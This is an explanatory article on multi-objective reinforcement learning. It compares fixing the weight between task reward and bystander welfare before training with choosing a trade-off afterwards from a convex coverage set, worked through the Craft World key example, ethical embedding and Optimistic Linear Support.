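# Choosing the weight between task reward and harm to bystanders after training: multi-objective reinforcement learning

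## Task reward, bystander welfare and the weight between them

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software agents learn to pursue several goals at once, with a separate score for each goal. It suits problems where the goals conflict. For example, the operator of a water reservoir wants to generate electricity but also has to supply farms with water and prevent flooding along the shore, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. Goals can conflict in the same way when an agent shares its surroundings with people or other agents, because avoiding harm to them often makes the agent perform worse on its own task. Someone has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

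An agent that learns only from task reward gives no weight to harm to bystanders. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over, and it might do much worse for a tiny gain in speed. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot foresee every fragile thing in every room. Amodei and colleagues also argued that disturbing the environment is only a stand-in for the real concern, harm to the interests of others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On that view, the calculation should include the bystander's gains and losses as well as the task.

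### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state, meaning the relevant facts about its environment at that moment, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In a small grid world, the state might be the agent's position and what it is carrying, and the actions might be to step in some direction or pick something up. A reward of −1 for every step would encourage the agent to finish quickly.

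One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over that episode. Many systems shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy randomises, for instance by turning left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Randomising is not always acceptable, and patients would probably object to a treatment policy that picked their medicine at random. Returns vary between episodes because the environment, the policy or both can involve chance, so the goal of training is normally to find the policy with the highest expected return. With a single reward this goal is well defined, because any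 two policies can be compared by their expected returns, and either one is higher or they tie.

### A reward with several parts

The multi-objective version changes one thing. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set it out, the environment returns a vector of rewards at each step, one number per objective. With one objective for the task and one for the bystander, the value of a policy π is also a pair:

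$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = (V^{\pi}_{\text{task}},\, V^{\pi}_{\text{bystander}})$$

This is the policy's return pair, always in the order (task, bystander).

Pairs do not line up the way single numbers do. Take three policies with return pairs (10, 2), (8, 5) and (7, 4). The policy at (8, 5) beats the one at (7, 4) on both counts, so nobody who wants more of each has a reason to choose (7, 4). Between (10, 2) and (8, 5) the numbers alone settle nothing. The formal term for the clear case is Pareto dominance. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

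$$V^{\pi}_i \ge V^{\pi'}_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i \text{ for some } i$$

The Pareto front consists of the return pairs that no other policy dominates, here (10, 2) and (8, 5). Along the front, any gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies these definitions to trucks, with safety, time and energy as the objectives.

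To pick a point on the front one needs a utility function, any rule that turns a return pair into a single score. The simplest and by far the most common is linear scalarization, a weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = w_{\text{task}}\, V^{\pi}_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{bystander}}\, V^{\pi}_{\text{bystander}}$$

Textbook versions make the two weights positive and have them add up to 1. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so one can equally fix the task's weight at 1 and keep a single number α for the bystander:

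$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = V^{\pi}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, V^{\pi}_{\text{bystander}}$$

The weight α is the number of units of task reward that one unit of bystander welfare is worth. If a selfish policy yields 10 units of task reward and 2 of bystander welfare, and another policy yields 8 and 5, the selfish policy scores higher at α = 0.5 (11 against 10.5) but lower at α = 1 (12 against 13).

### Two agents and one key

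*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small experiment to show how such a weight affects behaviour. Two agents start in the top-left corner of Craft World, a grid environment loosely modelled on Minecraft. Each has to make a box and then leave. To make a box, an agent must collect wood, a hammer and a key, and carry them to a factory that only the key opens. There is one key, which starts at a storage point near the entrance. A second storage point is near the bottom-right corner, on the way out. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1.

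Only one agent learns. The other, the bystander, follows rules that the researchers wrote beforehand. Until it has a box, it goes for the key if the key is available, then the hammer, then the wood, and once it has all three it heads to the factory. After making its box, it drops the key at the storage point near the exit and leaves. If it has the wood and hammer but cannot find the key, it goes to the same storage point and waits for the learner to bring the key back. The bystander therefore cannot bargain, retaliate or adapt. This keeps the learner's problem within the standard mathematics, but it makes for a rather passive model of the other party.

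Alamdari and colleagues then gave the learner a share in the other agents' rewards. In the general form, with the learner as agent 1, its reward at each step is

$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i} \alpha_i \sum_{j} P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j$$

where the outer sum runs over the other agents, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that the $j$-th candidate on a list of reward functions is the true one for agent $i$. The numbers $\alpha_i$ are what they call caring coefficients. For one bystander with a known reward function, and with α₁ fixed at 1, the formula shrinks to the learner's own reward plus α times the bystander's. The experiment used no discounting, so over a whole episode the learner maximises exactly the weighted sum of the return pair given above. At α = 0 it is oblivious to the bystander.

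Training produced three different behaviours, labelled A, B and C here:

| Outcome | What the learner does | Return pair (task, bystander) | Caring coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes its box and exits without returning the key | (−24, −123) | from 0 to 1/90 |
| B | Makes its box and returns the key on the way out | (−25, −33) | between 1/90 and 1 |
| C | Lets the bystander use the key first and waits its turn | (−33, −25) | above 1 |

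None of the three pairs dominates another. Going from A to B, the learner loses one point and the bystander gains 90, so hardly anyone would defend A. Going from B to C, the learner loses 8 and the bystander gains 8, so the total stays at −58 and the two agents swap places in the queue. Whether B or C is right depends on whose time matters more, which the environment does not specify.

The agent's behaviour switches at weights of 1/90 and 1, where the weighted sums of adjacent outcomes tie. Alamdari and colleagues calculated these points by hand. The lower one is easy to miss, since an agent given a weight of 0.011 strands its neighbour, while one given 0.012 returns the key. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that designers often set weights in advance and adjust them by trial and error, and that small adjustments can change behaviour drastically.

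A larger coefficient does not always benefit everyone. In the conference version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) had the agents act one after the other instead of simultaneously. As the coefficient rose, the first agent went from returning the key to hauling extra materials to the factory for its successor, and the pair's average reward fell. When there are several bystanders, protecting one can also harm another. In another example from the paper, an agent walks through a neighbour's garden at a coefficient of 0, goes around it at 1, and builds a fence at 10, losing 50 points. The fence protects the garden but forces a third agent to take the longer path.

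All of these behaviours came from separate training runs. For the key experiment, Alamdari and colleagues trained the learner at three values of the coefficient. For the successive version in 2021, they trained it 700 times, raising the coefficient from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01, which took a little over two and a half hours on one machine. That many runs are easy in a grid world but impractical for an agent that takes weeks to train. Whoever trains such an agent has to choose a coefficient, or a handful of them, before seeing the behaviour that follows. Hayes and colleagues call this an educated guess, since doubling the weight on an objective does not necessarily double the result.

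The choice of α also remains fixed after training. A policy trained at α = 0.5 returns the key and can't be adjusted to wait its turn, even if its owner later learns that the bystander is in a hurry. Can one round of training produce A, B and C together, so that the owner can choose between them afterwards?

### Putting a number on the bystander's welfare

Whenever the weight is chosen, the choice requires a usable measure of how well the bystander is doing, which is a strong assumption. In Craft World, the trade-off depends on a penalty that the researchers chose. The bystander's −123 in outcome A includes a penalty of 100 for being unable to finish its task without the key. Without that penalty, the bystander's total would be −23, the best of the three, and A would dominate both B and C, so exiting with the key would count as the best policy for everybody. Any penalty above 10 keeps all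 three outcomes on the Pareto front, but its size still determines how little weight on the bystander's welfare is enough to get the key returned.

Designers can write down a bystander's rewards in a toy world, but elsewhere they have to find out what those rewards are. The formula for the learner's reward allows for some uncertainty, since it takes a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each, but somebody still has to supply the list. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the caring coefficients to AI agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It still assumes that this information is given, this time as a set of value functions (functions that assign each state its expected future return). In 2021 the group had suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as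 ways to get such information, but tried none of them. Alamdari and colleagues warned in 2022 that an inaccurate distribution can reward behaviour that is actually harmful to others.

Watching a bystander can only partly reveal what it wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what can be inferred about a reward function from demonstrations or stated preferences. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, and no amount of further data can separate them. One source of this ambiguity is scale. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its best course of action unchanged, because scaling by a positive constant only changes the units (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

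Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless when every compatible reward function leads to the same result, so someone who only wants to reproduce the bystander's behaviour can pick any unit for its rewards. The unit does matter in a weighted sum of two agents' rewards. If the bystander's rewards in Craft World were ten times as large, the bystander would behave as before, but the switches would move from coefficients of 1/90 and 1 to 1/900 and 1/10. A coefficient of 1 means equal concern only if both agents' rewards are already in the same unit.

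Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats people's utilities as comparable exactly when they can all be expressed in a common unit. A planner who respects certain conditions in the tradition of the economist Kenneth Arrow will then always maximise the plain sum of utilities. If the time step is the common unit in Craft World, such a planner would set the coefficient to 1, the value at which B and C tie. Money is an obvious candidate for a common unit elsewhere, but the same paper finds that even money measures based on identical reference prices can fail to meet the criterion. Alamdari and colleagues also raise the difficulty and suggest that one might use the caring coefficients to correct for differences of scale, though they concede that suitable values may be hard to find. A coefficient used this way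 both converts units and expresses how much the bystander counts, and readers cannot separate the two from the number alone.

There is also disagreement about what the number should measure. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish theories that define welfare as good and bad experiences from those that define it as satisfied preferences. One of their tests is similar to the single key. A language-model agent has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a second agent arrives that can't run anything unless the first gives up a place. Giving up a place might help the newcomer get what it wants or spare it a bad experience, and Cassel and colleagues found the two hard to distinguish in practice. They counted how often five models gave up jobs, which measures the behavior of the agent with the resource but doesn't establish whether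 the newcomer has any welfare.

One way around unknown goals is to measure something more general. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used empowerment, which is roughly the influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. In their version it is the mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that results a few steps later:

$$E(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

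Empowerment is high when knowing the agent's actions reveals a lot about the resulting state, and zero when its actions make no difference. They set H to 3 steps and placed an assistant, the user it served and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grid layouts. The trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the trained assistant's abilities and objective. The rate was highest for an assistant that worked towards the user's inferred goals and could freeze the bystander in place.

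A designer can use empowerment without guessing bystanders' goals, but it is a crude proxy for their welfare. Amodei and colleagues observed that a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, the same as any other choice between two options. Alamdari and colleagues noted that empowerment can also include control over features of the environment that nobody cares to control.

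Using a common unit does not settle the weight either. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant devoted to the user alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user's reward fell significantly. The sum weighted the two parties equally, but Yang and colleagues saw "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

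## The case for fixing the weight before training

A designer has to give the agent something to maximise, even with no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Designers usually choose one weight, add the two weighted rewards and train once. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that researchers often put ethics into an agent as one more reward signal next to profit or efficiency. Fixing a single weight early is appealing partly because it is convenient, but there are also serious arguments for it.

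### One policy to test and one person to ask

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the learner in Craft World will leave with the key and strand its neighbour. If the designer fixed the caring coefficient at 0.5, the inspector has one policy to examine, and can run it a few hundred times, count how often the neighbour gets stuck, and certify the result. If the owner can change the coefficient afterwards, the inspector has to certify every setting the owner might use. Tests at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would all go well, yet at 0.01 the learner keeps the key. The inspector could approve only a limited range of settings, but would then need to know where the safe range begins. That takes one line of arithmetic in Craft World, but nobody can work it out by hand for a delivery robot.

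A fixed weight also leaves a clear record of who chose it and when, so that person can be asked why. If harm follows, an investigator can check whether the weight was too low or whether training failed to produce behaviour that matched it. With an adjustable agent, the operator's setting is another possible cause, and the designer and the operator can blame each other.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, fix the weight before training for a related reason. They design environments in which other people will train agents, and they don't know what learning algorithms those people will use or what their priorities will be. So they merge the task reward and the ethical reward into one number before handing the environment over. The agent receives only that number, so it cannot reduce the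 weight on the ethical reward.

An adjustable policy has to split its training among many weights, so it may do worse at each than a policy trained for that weight alone. Training a separate policy for each of several weights also takes a lot of computing time. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, on three ethical dilemmas, such as whether to kill harmless animals for food. They tried five linear weights per dilemma, with three runs for each, for a total of 45 runs of about three hours each on a high-end graphics processor. A designer who already knew the right weight for each dilemma could have skipped four fifths of those runs.

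The case for fixing the weight before training depends on the designer knowing the right weight. If the designer guesses badly, the policy will be bad, even if it is precise and people know who chose the weight.

### Ethical embedding

For one kind of requirement, the designer can calculate the weight instead of guessing it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to find a weight that makes ethical behaviour the agent's best option, using a method called ethical embedding.

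Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from separate rewards. The individual reward $R_0$ is for the agent's own task. The ethical reward has two parts. $R_N$ is zero or negative and punishes breaches of a norm, while $R_E$ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy counts as ethical if its expected totals on $R_N$ and $R_E$ are each the highest any policy can get. The designer wants the ethical policy that does best on the task, which they call ethical-optimal.

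The agent then trains on a single merged reward:

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

This is a linear scalarization that adds the two ethical parts together and uses the weight vector $(1, w)$. By the theorem, if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite $w$ is large enough that every policy that is optimal for the merged reward is ethical-optimal.

The proof is fairly intuitive. Take an unethical policy π that earns more on the task than the ethical-optimal policy π\*. By definition it earns less on the ethical side, so raising $w$ hurts it relative to π\*, and it falls behind once

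$$w > \frac{V_0^{\pi^*\text{'s rival}} - V_0^{\pi^*}}{V_{\text{eth}}^{\pi^*} - V_{\text{eth}}^{\pi^*\text{'s rival}}}$$

where the rival is π. The numerator is what the agent gives up on its task by behaving ethically, and the denominator is what it gains ethically. In a finite environment there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. Any $w$ above it defeats every unethical policy at once.

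Checking every policy would take far too long, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues go through three steps:

1. They compute the policies that come first for at least one value of $w$. For this they adapt Convex Hull Value Iteration, an algorithm that keeps a set of return vectors for each state where ordinary value iteration keeps one number.
2. From this set they pick out the policy with the highest ethical return.
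3. They solve for the values of $w$ at which that policy beats all the others in the set.

The first step takes most of the computing time. With $n$ policies in the set, it takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration.

Their example is a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent gets 20 for being at its destination and −1 otherwise. Throwing the rubbish at another agent costs 10 on the ethical side, and putting it in a bin earns 10. Three policies come first for some weight. Their returns, with later rewards discounted, are as follows:

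| Policy | What the agent does | Return pair (task, ethical) | Weight at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the rubbish at the other agent | (4.67, −10) | below 0.24 |
| Regimented | Gets past without hitting anyone | (2.27, 0) | from 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | Takes the rubbish to the bin | (0.59, 2.4) | above 0.7 |

The last two policies tie at a weight of exactly 0.7, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71. An agent trained with a standard algorithm then learned to use the bin.

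The result depends heavily on what the designer counts as ethical. A weight of 0.3 is enough to stop the agent from hurting anybody. Raising it to 0.71 makes the agent tidy up as well, but reduces its remaining task return by about three quarters. The definition of an ethical policy requires the most praiseworthy behaviour available, which is more than many people would expect of a passer-by.

When an agent can meet a requirement completely, though, the method removes one of the difficulties with units, because the threshold changes with the scale of the rewards. If the ethical rewards had been a tenth of the size, the threshold would have risen from 0.7 to 7 and the behaviour would have stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) reports a similar result in a version of Pac-Man whose norms required the player to be "benevolent", which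 in practice meant not eating ghosts. A theorem prover checked each action against the norms, and any breach brought a punishment. The approach worked whatever the size of the punishment. The linear method also produced the same policy as a lexicographic one, which puts compliance first and uses the game score only to choose among equally compliant options.

### Embedding the key

The same steps work for Craft World, where the learner could leave with the key, return it on the way out or let the neighbour go first. If the designer requires only that the neighbour can always finish its task, the only forbidden policy is leaving with the key. Any coefficient above 1/90 then guarantees that an optimal learner makes the key available.

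If the designer instead treats the neighbour's whole return as the ethical reward, the ethical policy is to wait, because waiting gives the neighbour the highest return. The threshold then rises to 1. The theorem holds for both requirements but is no basis for choosing between them.

A weight just above the threshold is also rather fragile, because the theorem is about optimal policies and real training often stops a little short of the optimum. At a coefficient of 0.012, returning the key beats keeping it by only 0.08 points, less than a tenth of one step. At about 0.09, returning it beats both alternatives by more than 7 points. Someone who has all three return pairs can see this difference and choose the safer coefficient.

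Ethical embedding computes the available trade-offs before it sets the weight, so the designer can see the outcomes before choosing. This makes it a less pure example of fixing the weight early. The user still receives one policy with the choice built in, and cannot switch to another trade-off even though the designer has already calculated the alternatives.

### When the environment is too large to solve

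Exact embedding needs an agent that observes the full state and a learning algorithm that reaches the optimum. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues dropped both assumptions and searched for the weight by trial. They first trained agents lexicographically, with ethics strictly first, as a reference for how well a population could behave. They then tried a weight, trained agents on the merged reward and compared the agents' ethical return with the reference. If the return was close enough, they tried a lower weight, and if not, a higher one. Each trial halved the remaining interval.

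The test was a game in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple on 85% of attempts and inefficient ones on 15%, so the inefficient agents depend on donations. Giving away an apple lowers an agent's individual reward by 1 and raises its ethical reward by 0.7. If the weight on the ethical reward is below about 1.43, a donation therefore reduces the agent's immediate combined reward.

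The search found a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were. At these weights, everyone survived in 100% of episodes with two efficient agents and 98% with four, compared with 10% and 66% when the ethical weight was zero. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and brought little further ethical gain, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues looked for the lowest weight that worked.

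Each search took seven training runs, one for the reference and six for candidate weights. This weakens the claim that fixing the weight early puts all the training effort into one policy, because that is true only once the weight is known.

### Is one number enough?

Merging the rewards before training also assumes that a single number can give the agent all the information it needs. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defended a very broad version of that assumption in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For instance, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. They thought one reward could also handle multiple goals, since it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They treated multi-objective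 learning as a solution for special cases and preferred a general method that would cover those cases too. If they are right, a designer can include the bystander's welfare in the weighted sum and train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagreed on several grounds, only some of which concern when to choose the weight. The most relevant is that priorities can change. An agent that receives a vector can act on its current goal while it also learns about goals it may have later, and can then adapt almost immediately. An agent that receives only the merged reward can't do this. At a coefficient of 0.5, a learner that returns the key receives a total of −41.5 and can't tell how much of that was its own delay and how much its neighbour's, so it can't work out what the same behaviour would be worth at a coefficient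 of 2. Fixing the weight early has no equivalent advantage, but keeping the rewards separate helps only when the new priority concerns something already in the vector. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a newly identified objective may require changes to the system itself.

They also argue that the engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not bear the responsibility for its use. This weakens the appeal to a single accountable designer, because naming someone means little if that person had no authority to make the decision. But the decision could still come before training. A hospital's ethics board, for example, could choose a weight beforehand if someone could show it the likely outcomes. Ethical embedding can do that for a small environment, but for a large one somebody has to train many policies first.

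Their remaining arguments matter less for timing:

- They point out that no linear weight favours outcomes in the concave part of the Pareto front. That is a reason to use a different utility function, but a designer could fix a non-linear one before training just as easily. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues did so when they trained their reference policy lexicographically.
- They note that food is worth more to a hungry animal, and take this as evidence against a single objective in nature. But hunger is part of the animal's state, and a reward function can depend on the state. A designer could make the coefficient rise whenever the agent sees that its neighbour is in a hurry.
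- They argue that separate objectives make it easier to explain a bad outcome. An agent with a fixed weight can also keep separate tallies for the task and the bystander, so the benefit comes from recording both numbers and does not require an adjustable weight.
- They compare the pebble collector to the well-known thought experiment of an AI that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. That is a good reason to include other objectives, which a weighted sum does.

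Overall, the reply refutes the claim that one number is always enough. Its case against fixing the weight before training is narrower, applying only when priorities change in ways the designer did not foresee or the agent cannot observe.

### Where early fixing breaks down

The first problem is that even a careful designer may not know the right weight. The embedding theorem offers no guarantee when no policy satisfies every ethical demand. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. The robot should not push anyone into the river, and it should rescue anyone who has fallen in. If somebody is standing between the robot and a drowning person, it may be unable to do both. No value of $w$ settles this, because $w$ multiplies both demands equally, so the designer has to decide how they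 compare. Dargasz proposes an agent that learns such priorities from a human judge's feedback on particular cases.

Ranking values has a similar problem. In 2026, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published an extension that ranks several values in a fixed order and has the agent satisfy the highest first. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this gives the values the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might outweigh someone's welfare. A designer could write exceptions into the reward, but only those they thought of before training.

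Sometimes a designer who cannot name a weight can name an acceptable amount of harm. One of the methods that Singh and colleagues tested works this way. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the average number of violations per episode, and training adjusts the penalty λ to fit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average number of violations in recent episodes and η controls the size of the adjustment. The penalty λ rises when the agent goes over budget and falls when it stays under, and the method keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum. The designer doesn't have to convert harm into units of task reward, but must still choose a budget before training instead of a weight. Singh and colleagues tried four budgets, from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode.

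If priorities change after training, the owner of a fixed policy has to train a new one and, if the first needed a certificate, get the new one certified. Retraining is trivial for a Craft World learner. For a Craftax agent it takes three hours per run, which is tolerable if priorities change once a year but hardly practical if a change has to take effect the same afternoon.

Finally, one weight may not suit every deployment. In the apple game, the two populations had the same rules and differed only in how many agents were efficient. The weight of 1.72 that worked for one would have failed in the other, where even 2.34 was too low. Using the second population's higher weight everywhere would avoid that failure but might reduce the agents' own returns. Because the weight needed can vary by site, a certificate for a weight is less useful than a certificate for a policy at a particular site.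 A manufacturer with ten different sites might need ten searches of seven training runs each, or seventy runs in total.

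## The case for choosing later from a convex coverage set

If an agent has only one policy, its owner has to retrain it whenever priorities change. Developers can instead train before anyone has settled on a weight, keep every policy that might be needed, and choose between them later. This takes more training than aiming at a single weight that happens to be right. Supporters argue that people often can't know the right weight at training time, and that they choose better when they can see the options.

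### When nobody can name the weight yet

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. Economists can put a price on the passengers' lost time, and the operator buys pollution credits on an open market. But the price of credits changes constantly, and the network may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes a best one for any price. Each morning it scores the plans at that day's price and uses the best one. In this "unknown weights" scenario, the operator can state the weight as a number, but only after training.

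Sometimes nobody ever states the weight. A new train line might make the network faster but block a beautiful view, and the members of the committee deciding on it may disagree about how much the view is worth. The committee can look through the set and pick a plan directly, which Roijers and colleagues call decision support. An economist might price the view by how much losing it would lower nearby house prices. Roijers and colleagues accept that such conversions are possible in principle, but object that people then have to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between real alternatives. Decision analysts usually present the alternatives first and ask for preferences afterwards.

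In Craft World, for example, the learner and its neighbour share one key. Few people could say how many of their own steps one of their neighbour's steps is worth, but almost anyone could decide whether to give up one point to save their neighbour 90.

Hayes and colleagues add cases in which preferences change. A new government, for example, may have different views on military spending. An agent that retrains for every new government behaves badly while it adapts, whereas one with a set of policies computed in advance can switch immediately. In another case, the user reviews the chosen policy before it runs and finds that the objectives leave something out. A traffic controller might keep total pollution low but concentrate it around a school, so its designers would have to split pollution into two objectives and compute a new set.

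Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. One team combined both aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team examined policies from several utility functions and found some that were better than the original ones. This is only one example, but it shows why acceptable behaviour is weak evidence that the designer chose well, since a designer who stops at the first acceptable policy doesn't find out what else was available.

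The same reasoning applies to bystanders. Hayes and colleagues see nothing wrong with an altruistic agent treating other agents' utilities as its objectives, though they object to the reverse, treating an agent's objectives as separate agents.

### Which policies to keep

The owner doesn't need every policy, only enough of them to be ready for any preference that might come up. Roijers and colleagues begin with the utility functions that the user might turn out to have. The undominated set contains each policy that comes first for at least one of them:

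$$U(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \max_{\rho \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\rho}) \text{ for some } u\}$$

Here Π is the set of all policies the user allows, and ρ is any policy in it. The undominated set can be larger than necessary because policies can tie. A coverage set is any subset of the undominated set that still contains a top-scoring policy for every possible utility function. A problem has one undominated set but may have several coverage sets, because one can keep either of two tied policies.

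If the utility function is a linear scalarization with positive weights, these sets have special names. The undominated set becomes the convex hull:

$$CH(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \max_{\rho \in \Pi} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\rho} \text{ for some } \mathbf{w}\}$$

In geometry, a convex hull goes all the way round a set of points. Here it includes only the part that some positive weighting favours. A convex coverage set, or CCS, is a subset of this hull that satisfies

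$$\max_{\pi \in CCS(\Pi)} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \max_{\rho \in \Pi} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\rho} \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{w}$$

In words, whatever the weight, the set has a policy that no other policy beats. The sets nest as follows, with PF for the policies on the Pareto front:

$$CCS(\Pi) \subseteq CH(\Pi) \subseteq PF(\Pi)$$

A policy that scores highest for some positive weights must be on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would score higher with those weights. But a Pareto-optimal policy may not score highest for any weights.

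The convex hull can be far larger than a CCS when policies may randomise. Suppose the learner in Craft World tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between returning the key on its way out (B) and letting its neighbour go first (C). Its expected return pair is (−29, −29), halfway between (−25, −33) and (−33, −25). With a caring coefficient of 1 it scores −58, the same as B and C, so it belongs to the convex hull. So do the infinitely many other mixtures of B and C. A CCS can omit all of these mixtures because it already contains B and C.

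A CCS never needs a stochastic policy. Once the weight is fixed, the problem has a single reward, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so a finite CCS exists. A hospital with a linear utility function therefore loses nothing by refusing to choose treatments at random.

### Three lines for Craft World

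With the task's weight fixed at 1, a policy's score is a straight line in the caring coefficient α. The task return is the height of the line at α = 0, and the bystander's return is its slope. The third policy, A, leaves with the key and strands the neighbour. The three lines are

$$A: -24 - 123\alpha \qquad B: -25 - 33\alpha \qquad C: -33 - 25\alpha$$

A begins highest but falls steeply, because each unit of α adds another 123 points of the neighbour's loss to the score. C begins lowest and falls most gently. Setting the lines equal in pairs gives the places where they cross:

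- A and B tie when 90α = 1, so α = 1/90.
- B and C tie when 8α = 8, so α = 1.
- A and C tie when 98α = 9, so α = 9/98, or about 0.092.

The table gives the scores at these coefficients and a few others.

| Coefficient α | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | −25 | −33 | A |
| 1/90 | −25.37 | −25.37 | −33.28 | A and B |
| 9/98 | −35.30 | −28.03 | −35.30 | B |
| 0.5 | −85.5 | −41.5 | −45.5 | B |
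| 1 | −147 | −58 | −58 | B and C |
| 2 | −270 | −91 | −83 | C |

On a graph of score against weight, the best available score follows A's line up to a weight of 1/90, B's line from there to 1, and C's line beyond 1. This upper edge is called the upper envelope, and it is straight except for bends at 1/90 and 1. The lines for A and C cross more than 7 points below it, because B scores higher than both at that weight. If no other policy reaches the envelope, one of these three is best at every possible weight.

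That partly answers the argument from testing. An inspector only has to examine three behaviours instead of certifying every setting between 0 and infinity. The inspector could also reject A and delete it from the set. B would then be the best remaining policy for every coefficient below 1, and no setting would strand the neighbour.

### Optimistic Linear Support

These calculations were easy because Alamdari and colleagues had already reported the three return pairs. Usually one has only a solver, which takes a weight and returns the best policy for it. Roijers and colleagues noted in their survey that there are infinitely many weights, so covering them all with finitely many solves would be nontrivial. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) presents an algorithm that does this, Optimistic Linear Support, which uses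 each result from the solver to choose the next weight to try.

The algorithm starts with the two extremes. The solver returns A at a coefficient of 0 and C with all the weight on the neighbour. But with no weight on the task, a version of C in which the learner wastes ten steps after the neighbour has left would tie with C. Giving the neglected objective a tiny positive weight prevents this.

Next, the algorithm evaluates the coefficient 9/98, where the two known policies tie at −35.30. The first two solves show that no policy can get more than −24 on the task or more than −25 for the neighbour. A policy that achieved both would score −26.30, 9 points better than anything found so far. The "optimistic" in the algorithm's name refers to this estimate. The solver then runs at 9/98 and returns B, which scores −28.03.

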